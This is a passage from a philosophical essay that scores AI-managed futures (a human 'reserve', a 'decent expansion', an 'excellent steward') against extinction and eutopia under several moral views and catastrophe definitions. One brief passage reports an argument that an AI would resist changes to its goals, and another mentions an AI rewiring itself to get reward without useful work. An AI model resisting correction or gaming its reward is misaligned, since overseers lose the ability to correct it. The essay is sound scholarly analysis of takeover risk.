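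The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that power over someone can amount to domination even if nobody exercises it. Robert Sparrow applies this idea to AI in "Friendly AI Will Still be our Master". On this view, even an excellent AI steward would dominate humans if it could turn against them whenever it liked. Bales takes no position on whether Pettit and Sparrow are right, but mentions that AI systems could set up institutions that limit their own power over humans. Such limits might end the domination but leave humans disenfranchised, since AI systems that couldn't interfere with people on Earth could still decide what happens everywhere else.

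In the reserve, AI systems might hardly interfere with humans. Bales suggests that they have most reason to control us when their abilities fall in a middle range, where they can overpower humans but still find human labour useful or human resistance dangerous. More capable systems might leave us alone. He describes a future in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. This could happen because the AI systems care about us a little, or because humans have weapons that could do them more damage than seizing the Earth would be worth.

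People on such an Earth could still elect governments, write laws and argue about schools. They would have lost very little if what matters in itself is that communities run their own affairs, but almost everything if it matters that humans choose what becomes of the galaxy. Bales leaves open whether to call this disempowerment, because he finds it hard to separate what the word means from whether the situation is bad.

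Under his definition of disenfranchisement, humanity isn't disenfranchised if one human dictator decides everything, because it still influences civilisation through that person. Yet almost everyone has as little say as they would under AI systems. Even in a democracy, one person's vote hardly ever changes the result. So if losing human control to AI is bad in itself, the reason can't just be that individuals lose influence, since most have very little to lose. The reason might be that they can no longer take part in a shared decision, but then a human dictatorship is bad for the same reason.

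How AI systems gained control may matter too. Bales observes that if AI systems carried out a plan that humans had made before going extinct, humanity would in a sense still be directing civilisation. The same could be true if people had carefully and freely chosen the goals of an excellent steward. The generation that chose them would have made the most important decision in history, and all later generations would have to live with it. Someone who values self-rule for its own sake has to say whether one such decision is enough.

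### Bostrom's and Ord's categories

Writers on existential risk drew up lists of catastrophes well before AI-managed futures became a common topic. In Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, the classes refer to "posthumanity", meaning a society of beings with far greater abilities and much longer lives than ours, which humans might one day become. There are four of them:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster.
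- **Crunches:** human life continues, but humanity can never develop into posthumanity.
- **Shrieks:** humans or their creations do reach posthumanity, but in a form that covers only a tiny part of what could be achieved and would be desirable.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually and irrevocably loses what we value, or achieves only a minuscule degree of it.

The reserve could be a crunch if people stay much as they are now. Bostrom's examples of a crunch include a world government that permanently stops progress, which he compares to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where most people are comfortable. But AI systems that run a civilisation might count as a form of posthumanity, in which case the reserve is a shriek. In a note, Bostrom considers nearly the same case, a badly programmed superintelligence that decides to hold humanity back indefinitely, and concludes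 that it would be a shriek unless the superintelligence was too limited to count as posthumanity. He calls the alternative a "whimper", probably a slip for "crunch", since the note belongs to his list of crunches and the condition fits that class.

The other two versions are harder to classify because, as Bostrom says, we can't tell which scenarios are shrieks unless we know what is desirable. A decent expansion is a shriek if good but ordinary lives are an extremely narrow part of what would be desirable, as they may be on a fussy view. On an easygoing view, it may not belong to any of the four classes. It could also become a whimper if the AI systems competed with one another, since competition to settle space favours those that spend everything on further settlement. An excellent steward that lasts doesn't seem to fit any class.

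Bostrom also has a more general test that doesn't rely on the idea of posthumanity. He calls a disaster "terminal" if it kills its victims or irreversibly and radically reduces their "potential to live the sort of life they aspire to". For an individual, a life sentence in prison is terminal, even though the prisoner may live for decades. People in a reserve can have the life they aspire to if they want good work, friends and a family, but not if they want humanity to settle the stars or decide its own future.

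A problem with this test is that AI systems might change what people want. If everyone came to want nothing beyond Earth, this would not count as a catastrophe under the test, even though the rest of the universe would still be empty.

Ord's categories allow for such a future. He sorts existential catastrophes into extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation continues but is stuck in a terrible form "with little or no value". He then divides dystopias by who wants them: nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some want an enforced one, and most or all want a desired one. A reserve whose human inhabitants are content could be a desired dystopia. If they resent it, the dystopia is undesired when we count only humans, but enforced when we also count the AI systems that want to keep it.

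A safe future that humans no longer steer is a dystopia only if it has little or no value. The future under the excellent steward has too much value to qualify, even if every human resents it. The reserve might qualify, but "terrible" is a strange word for a world in which everyone is well off. The word fits only if it describes the whole future, including the galaxies that AI systems left empty, rather than the inhabitants' lives.

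### Descriptive and evaluative labels

"Extinct" and "disempowered" describe what has happened to humans, while "dystopia" and "existential catastrophe" also imply that the result is bad. Greaves calls a definition purely descriptive if it uses no evaluative concepts. She reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to her that such a definition of existential catastrophe might have advantages. For example, scientists might discuss the subject more readily, since they often avoid evaluative language. She thinks it would be more natural to keep the evaluative concept and use it to decide which events deserve study. Scientists could then investigate an AI lock-in without judging how bad it would be.

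The choice also affects what people with different values disagree about. They can agree on which events fit a descriptive label and still disagree about how bad those events are. If the label is evaluative, they can agree that anything it covers is terrible, so their disagreement is about which events it covers. Greaves doesn't think either kind of label is clearly better for discussion.

All three versions of the AI-managed future count as disenfranchisement, so we can't tell from that label whether the universe is almost empty or nearly perfect. The label "existential catastrophe", on an evaluative definition, might separate those two outcomes, but we couldn't tell from it whether humans are in control, or even alive.

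People can also combine the two by starting with an evaluative definition and replacing or supplementing part of it with a description they think picks out the important real cases. Greaves calls this "going descriptive". Someone who expects AI control to waste nearly all of the universe could write "permanent loss of human control" into the definition of existential catastrophe. This would tell governments more clearly what to prevent. But it relies on that person's beliefs about ethics and how AI systems would behave, and anyone who thinks AI would probably be an excellent steward would have good reason to reject it.

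### Is disempowerment a catastrophe if people survive?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, come close to that definition. They argue that humanity's permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and that it could happen without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for human labour. If AI systems did nearly all the work, companies wouldn't need workers, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent their citizens.

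In what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich, perhaps through investments or a universal basic income, but control an ever smaller share of the economy. Eventually almost all economic activity might serve AI operations, such as vast computations that humans can't understand and have no use for. They argue this would be an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life fell below today's, because humanity could no longer direct resources to goals it chose. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet even basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

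Relative disempowerment closely resembles the reserve, where humans lose control and resources are also wasted. Under the excellent steward, humans lose control but resources aren't wasted, a case Kulveit and colleagues don't discuss. The steward is still a catastrophe if what counts is whether humans can direct resources to their own ends, but not if the loss lies mainly in what the AI economy produces. Their argument is more convincing as a warning that a safe future might not stay safe. People with no economic or political leverage depend entirely on the AI systems' continuing goodwill, and the definition of an AI-managed future assumes that this goodwill lasts.

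The AI safety researcher Nate Soares expects a rogue superintelligence to ruin the future permanently and, at best, to keep humans as something like zoo animals. This comparison combines two complaints. The first is that zoo animals can't live as they otherwise would, which is closer to incapacitation than to disenfranchisement. People in a well-run reserve, by contrast, could travel, study and raise families as they liked. The second complaint is that the future outside the zoo is ruined, and it applies to the reserve too, however free its inhabitants are.

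In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi rely only on the second complaint. They imagine a superintelligence that disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* as we have conserved giant pandas. They count this as an existential catastrophe because the future has so little value. A panda reserve could be equally pleasant in a wonderful human civilisation or an awful one, so we can't judge the civilisation by how its pandas live. Likewise, we can't judge an AI civilisation by how well it looks after humans. If the AI civilisation filled the galaxies with flourishing lives, their reason for calling the case a catastrophe would no longer apply.

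Greaves goes further. She allows for worthy successors, so an AI takeover need not be an existential catastrophe even if humans go extinct. It would be odd to accept this and still count the excellent steward as a catastrophe just because humans survive without control. Someone who thinks human self-rule matters greatly in itself should reject Greaves's conclusion and count the steward as a catastrophe. But the reserve can still be an existential catastrophe by Greaves's definition, if people expected much more from the future before the takeover.

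These positions all evaluate the outcome, but Bales adds that our attitude may also depend on when we ask. Suppose humans and AI systems share a civilisation, the AI systems have moral status, and they make most of the decisions because they far outnumber humans. Once that society exists, the arrangement may be just, and humans may have no right to overturn it. That doesn't mean people today, who can still choose whether to create those AI systems, should want such a society.

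## How does an AI-managed future score against extinction and eutopia?

People deciding today whether to risk such a society need to know how good it would be and what they could otherwise expect. Nobody can measure either, but rough numbers can show which assumptions matter. The table scores the reserve, the decent expansion and the excellent steward on a scale from 0 (extinction) to 1 (the best feasible future), with a eutopia scoring at least 0.9. All scores except the fixed 0s and 1s are illustrative.

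| Moral view (illustrative scores) | Extinction | Reserve | Decent expansion | Excellent steward | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and impartial | 0 | about 0 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Bounded, with a low ceiling | 0 | 0.8 | almost 1 | almost 1 | 1 |
| Product, with human self-rule as a factor | 0 | about 0 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 1 |
| Existing people only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

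On the linear view, the reserve scores about 10⁻²² because it uses one of the 10²² star systems within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a similar future 0.0001 in one of their examples, but either number is small enough to give the same verdicts. The decent expansion scores 0.02, assuming that AI systems use every galaxy but their average use is only a fiftieth as good as the best. Nobody knows the true ratio, but if it is between 3 and 1,000, 50 is roughly midway in proportional terms. The steward scores 0.95 instead of 1 to allow for some waste and mistakes.

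The bounded view in the table subtracts bads from goods before applying a ceiling to humanity's contribution. The reserve scores 0.8 because Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia that score in their example of such a view. One curve that fits is x/(x + 0.25), where x is 1 for common-sense utopia. The other two versions are large enough to almost reach the ceiling.

A score of 0.8 is too high for some reserves. Common-sense utopia has a hundred billion people at a time, so a reserve of ten billion equally happy people has x = 0.1 and scores only 0.29. A score of 0.8 also requires the rest of the universe to be free of suffering. If the machinery that AI systems build elsewhere causes as much suffering as there is happiness on Earth, the two cancel out and the reserve scores 0. The same amount of suffering would make almost no difference to the decent expansion, because it has 10²²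 good star systems. With a low ceiling, a future is therefore near eutopia only if it is large enough and contains little suffering.

The product view multiplies the linear score by a score for human self-rule, which is 1 if humans direct civilisation and 0.1 in all three AI-managed futures. The AI-managed futures score above 0 on self-rule because people could still elect governments and run their own communities. Even the steward then falls to 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. Its total is this low only because the view multiplies the two scores. If self-rule instead contributes a tenth of the total and everything else the rest, the steward scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865.

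An excellent AI steward is an odd idea on the product view, because a system that knew what was best would know that its own rule was destroying 90% of the value, and would presumably hand power back if it could. It could also fill other galaxies with self-governing communities of digital people, which would help if self-rule matters in general. The low score therefore requires either that *human* self-rule is what matters or that a community set up by an AI system can't really govern itself.

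On the last view, only the welfare of people alive at the time of the takeover counts. The use of distant galaxies doesn't affect them, so all three versions get the same score. The score is 0.9 because these people are safe, healthy and rich, but might have still better lives in the best feasible future. This assumes that AI systems extend people's lives about as far as technology allows. If the best feasible future would give each person another 1,000 good years, but the AI systems let them die after 50, the score would be only 0.05.

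### Which versions are catastrophes?

An event that fixes the value of the future at m is an existential catastrophe if m is below (1 − α)e, where e is the future's expected value before the event. The next table applies this test for e = 0.08 and e = 0.72, and also gives the shortfall from the best feasible future.

| Version and moral view | Shortfall | Change if e = 0.08 | Change if e = 0.72 |
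|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve, linear or product | almost 100% | −100% | −100% |
| Decent expansion, product | 99.8% | −97.5% | −99.7% |
| Decent expansion, linear | 98% | −75% | −97% |
| Steward, product | 90.5% | +19% | −87% |
| Reserve, bounded | 20% | +900% | +11% |
| Any version, existing people only | 10% | +1,025% | +25% |
| Steward, linear | 5% | +1,088% | +32% |
| Decent expansion or steward, bounded | almost 0% | +1,150% | +39% |

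On the linear and product views, the reserve is a catastrophe whichever prior we use. The steward is a catastrophe only on the product view, and only if people expected a lot from the future. It then loses 87% of expected value, which is enough if α is 50% but not if α is 90%. If people expected only 0.08, the steward raises expected value by 19% on the product view, even though it falls 90.5% short of the best future. With the same low expectation, the decent expansion loses 75% on the linear view, so whether it is a catastrophe also depends on α.

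Everything in the last four rows is an existential eucatastrophe under the low prior, but nothing is under the high prior. Greaves requires a gain comparable to the existing expected value, and the largest gain under the high prior is 39%.

However, people can't choose a moral view and a prior separately, because the expected value of the future depends on how they value each outcome. Suppose everyone agrees on what would happen without an AI takeover. There is a 20% chance of extinction, a 73% chance that humans expand into space and do as well as the AI systems in the decent expansion, and a 7% chance that humans do as well as the steward. These probabilities are illustrative too. On the linear view, expected value is

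0.73 × 0.02 + 0.07 × 0.95 ≈ 0.08.

The product view gives the same figure, since humans keep self-rule in both surviving futures. On the bounded view, both surviving futures score almost 1, so expected value is about 0.8. The view that counts only people alive today gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if they would do equally well with humans or AI systems in charge. The same forecast can therefore lead to a low or a high prior, depending on the view of value.

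Most of the eucatastrophes disappear once each view is given a prior consistent with it. On the bounded view, the reserve is worth about as much as people expected, because its safety makes up for its small size, while the decent expansion and the steward are 25% better than expected. For existing people, who gain only by escaping the 20% risk of extinction, all three versions are 25% better than expected. Someone with the bounded view could have a prior of 0.08 only if they thought extinction was about 92% likely, in which case an AI-managed future would save humanity from probable extinction.

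The steward is still a eucatastrophe on the linear view, because it multiplies expected value almost twelvefold. But on the bounded view, even a pleasant reserve can be a catastrophe if it is small. The reserve of ten billion people scores 0.29, so it loses 64% of the expected value of 0.8.

How much value the decent expansion by AI systems loses depends on how good ordinary uses of resources are, because they affect the value of both the expansion and the human future. If the best use is only three times as good as an ordinary one, the expected value of the human future rises to about 0.31, and the decent expansion, worth 0.33, is slightly better. If the best use is 1,000 times as good, the decent expansion loses 98.5% of expected value. The takeover removes a 7% chance of a near-best future in both cases, but that chance makes up almost all the expected value only when ordinary uses are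 poor.

The steward comes out 19% ahead on the product view because the forecast is so pessimistic about what humans would do with their freedom. This may surprise anyone who considers human self-rule essential. Someone more confident in humanity would have a higher prior. With e at 0.72 and α at 50%, they would call the steward a catastrophe if losing self-rule removed more than about 62% of the value of everything else.

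### If humans might regain control

The scores so far assume that AI control lasts, but AI systems might return it to humans. Suppose that expected value is 0.08 and that a takeover leads to a closed future worth 0.01. The loss is 87.5%, so the takeover is a catastrophe if α is 50%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that humans will get control back early on, and that the reopened future would be worth 0.1, the top of MacAskill's range for a surviving future. The takeover then leaves an expected value of

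0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.055,

and the loss is only 31%. The loss is below 50% whenever the chance of return is above one third. A slight chance makes little difference, as in Greaves's dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape. Here a 1% chance would reduce the loss from 87.5% to about 86%.

Greaves mentions that the definition of existential catastrophe could require irreversibility. In this example, that requirement would leave out the most useful information, because the loss depends on how likely a return is, not just on whether it is possible.

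The timing of the return also matters. If AI systems permanently commit half of all reachable resources before they return control, the reopened future is worth about half of 0.1 plus half of 0.01, or 0.055. With a 50% chance of return, the takeover leaves an expected value of 0.0325, a loss of 59%. Although the late return is as likely as the early one, the takeover is now a catastrophe if α is 50%.

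Growiec and Prettner (2025) treat an AI takeover as irreversible in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which models the economic gains and extinction risks of advanced AI. They expect AI capabilities to grow much faster than human abilities, even when technology assists humans. They also argue that an AI system would normally resist changes to its goals, because with different goals it would do less to achieve its present ones. If so, humans are likely to regain control only if the system's original goals include giving it back.

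Growiec and Prettner do consider one way AI control could end by accident. The system might stop working, for example because it modifies itself to receive unlimited reward without doing anything useful. But by then humans might not understand the technology that kept them alive or be able to run the factories without AI. They might fall back to a primitive economy amid violent conflict. Humans would control their future again, but it would probably be worth much less than the one they lost.

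Growiec and Prettner give two reasons why an AI that starts with good goals might not keep serving people well. People may learn something that shows the original goals were mistaken, or the AI may replace itself with a successor that interprets those goals differently. Growiec and Prettner therefore want the AI to be *corrigible*, by which they mean that it updates its idea of human welfare as it learns more, while protecting that idea from corruption.

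Suppose an AI steward worth 0.95 on the linear view might become worthless early on. If the future's expected value e is 0.08 and the loss threshold α is 50%, the steward's takeover is an existential catastrophe only if the chance of it becoming worthless is above about 96%. If e is 0.72, that chance only has to be above about 62%. People who expect less from the future can therefore have more doubt about the steward before its takeover counts as a catastrophe.

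### What people would lose by dying

On the linear view, the reserve and extinction both score about 0. These scores don't seem to reflect the billions of people who live well in the reserve and would die in an extinction. A moral scale that puts the two so close together may seem useless.

The scores for the reserve and extinction differ by the whole value of human life on Earth, which is tiny only in comparison with 10²² star systems. If these were the only options, anyone who accepted the linear view would still choose the reserve. Calling both existential catastrophes implies only that each destroys more than a fraction α of the value people expected, not that they are equally bad.

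This reply fails when there is a third option. On the linear view, a gamble with a 1 in 10²¹ chance of the best feasible future, and extinction otherwise, is about ten times as good as a guaranteed reserve, even though taking the gamble would almost certainly kill everyone. A person can accept the linear scores and still think taking the gamble would be wrong, but many people will reject the scores.

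They could give the interests of existing people a separate weight. Suppose the overall score is 90% the linear score and 10% the score for existing people. The reserve then scores about 0.09. On the shared forecast, expected value is 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.72 ≈ 0.145, so the reserve loses 38% of expected value. That is no longer a catastrophe at either of Greaves's thresholds, while extinction still loses 100%. A weight of about 7% on existing people is enough to bring the reserve's loss below 50%.

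This shows how much the harsh verdict on the reserve depends on giving almost no independent weight to people alive now. But the 7% figure assumes that a full point matters equally on both scales.

Someone who cares *only* about existing people would see no difference between the reserve and the steward, and would welcome either as an escape from a 20% risk of death. They would have no reason to worry about later generations, unless people alive today want those generations to flourish and we count satisfying that wish as part of their welfare.

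### An economic model of takeover

Growiec and Prettner also judge the future by how well humans do, but they include later generations. Their model begins with AI that can perform every economically valuable task better than people can. It has four probabilities:

- p₁ is the probability that such AI arrives within a given period.
- p₂ is the probability that it takes over important decisions if it arrives.
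- p₃ is the probability that its goals are incompatible with long-run human flourishing if it takes over.
- p₄ is the probability that it isn't corrigible if its goals start out compatible.

The probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, which they call p(doom), is then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If arrival and takeover are certain and the other two probabilities are 30% each, p(doom) is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51%.

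In Growiec and Prettner's model, people get utility from consumption, and extinction reduces utility to zero. The model adds up utility over time, giving less weight to later years. If humans stay in charge, consumption grows by 1.75% a year, because slow human decisions limit growth. If aligned and corrigible AI takes over, growth is much faster, and losing control does not in itself reduce utility. The model therefore always ranks this kind of takeover above no takeover.

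How much risk would be worth taking for it depends on whether utility has a ceiling. Growiec and Prettner compare two ways in which utility u could depend on consumption C:

- **Without a ceiling:** u = ln C.
- **With a ceiling:** u = 1 − 1/C, which never reaches 1.

Suppose later utility counts for 3% less each year and AI would raise growth to 30%. A planner acting for humanity would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction if utility has no ceiling, but only about a 1 in 100,000 chance if it does. Growiec and Prettner consider a ceiling more realistic because it fits better with studies of how people respond to risk.

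The planner's caution in the second result follows from an assumption that life can hardly get better. The figures imply that consumption starts at about 47,000 times the level at which utility is zero. With the ceiling on utility, people today already have 99.998% of the maximum, so almost any risk of extinction outweighs the gain from AI. Some people with an easygoing moral view might accept that assumption, but studies of how individuals treat ordinary financial risks are weak evidence for it.

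To compare this model with the scoring table, we can rescale the same figures so that extinction is 0 and an aligned, corrigible takeover is 1. Without a ceiling on utility, a future with no takeover scores 0.55, and a reserve in which people consume as much as they do today, with no further growth, scores 0.52. With the ceiling, both score almost 1. So a comfortable reserve is nearly as good as keeping humans in charge under either utility function.

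Growiec and Prettner count permanent disempowerment as doom, and they give doom the value of extinction when they calculate how much risk to accept. This is hard to reconcile with their utility functions, which would give a high score to a future where people live comfortably in a reserve run by AI. Their best outcome also involves a permanent loss of human control. They mention that people under AI rule might lose their sense of agency and purpose, and compare this to the life of zoo animals. A large enough loss could justify a low score, but the utility function would have to include agency and purpose as well as consumption.

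The model also omits nearly everything that distinguishes the reserve from the steward on the linear view. It gives no value to AI systems' experiences, and the number of galaxies people settle matters only through its effect on human consumption. With constant utility and a 3% discount rate, everything more than 200 years away contributes only about 0.25% of the total. So if most of the value at stake lies in the distant future, the model is better for estimating what the next few generations could gain or lose than for judging whether the AI-managed future is an existential catastrophe.

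### If AI successors live well

A utilitarian could object that an AI-managed future might deserve a high score even if humans went extinct. Unlike an asteroid that killed everyone, an AI takeover wouldn't end civilisation. AI systems could settle the galaxies and might have lives as good as ours or better. If we care equally about all beings that can feel, the main long-term effect of human extinction would be to change who lives in the future. The deaths would be terrible for the people who died, but they wouldn't destroy nearly all future value.

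On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, extinction scores 0 only if no morally valuable successor follows. If humans die out and AI systems use the galaxies as well as an excellent steward would, the future scores about 0.95 on the linear view and almost 1 on the bounded view. The presence of humans changes the linear score by only about 10⁻²². These two views therefore give little reason to distinguish an excellent steward that keeps humans from one that replaces them. However, the score is 0 if human self-rule is an essential factor or if only existing people count.

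This conclusion depends on what the successors are like, and AI systems might have no experiences at all. Suppose a civilisation of AI systems would be worth 0.1 if they can feel, the same as the average human future in the reversibility example, and nothing if they can't. With e at 0.08 and α at 50%, human extinction followed by such a civilisation is a catastrophe only if the chance that they can feel is below 40%. With α at 90%, the threshold is 8%. A person could easily put the chance between 8% and 40%, and would then count the event as a catastrophe with α at 50% but not at 90%.

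The objection is weaker if near-best futures are a narrow target. Reaching one takes more than lives worth living, because somebody has to aim at the best uses of resources. On the shared forecast, most of the expected value of 0.08 comes from a 7% chance that humans would aim at those uses. AI systems that lived decent lives but pursued other goals would leave a future worth about 0.02, a loss of 75% of expected value.

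A defender of the objection could answer that we have no good evidence that AI systems would be less likely than humans to aim at what is best, and that they might even be more likely to. This uncertainty doesn't make the two futures equally good. We still have to estimate how AI systems would treat each other and what they would want, and the answer may depend on how people build them. The objection shows that "AI systems killed everyone" doesn't by itself determine the impartial value of the future, but it gives no reason to assume that the value would be high.

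### Scores depend on the scorer's morality

The scores vary widely between moral views, but the rankings vary less. Extinction without successors comes last on all four views. Replacing a reserve with an excellent steward makes the future better on three of them and no worse on the fourth. A future in which humans did as well as the steward while keeping control would be far better than the steward's on the product view and about as good on the others. People with these views could therefore agree on some improvements even if they disagreed about the scores.

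They would still disagree when one improvement required giving up another. For example, a person who holds the linear view would prefer the steward to a human civilisation that uses the galaxies badly. Someone who cares only about existing people wouldn't mind which one they got if both were equally safe.

The score also depends on the steward's own morality. Growiec and Prettner point out that even an AI system that tries to increase human welfare has to decide how to add it up. If it maximises total welfare, it may create as many people as possible, even if their lives are barely worth living. If it maximises average welfare, it may keep the population small, by birth control or even by killing people. If it maximises the welfare of whoever is worst off, it will redistribute consumption until everyone has the same amount. The people scoring the future could therefore rate a system as a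 poor steward even if it did an excellent job by its own standards.

Averaging the views doesn't avoid the problem. If we weight the four equally, the reserve scores 0.425. Expected value on the shared forecast is about 0.42, so the reserve is almost exactly as good as expected. But this assumes that the distance between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. If we give the linear and product views 10,000 times as much weight as the other two, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's pairwise comparisons, the reserve loses 99.9% of expected value and is a catastrophe at either threshold.
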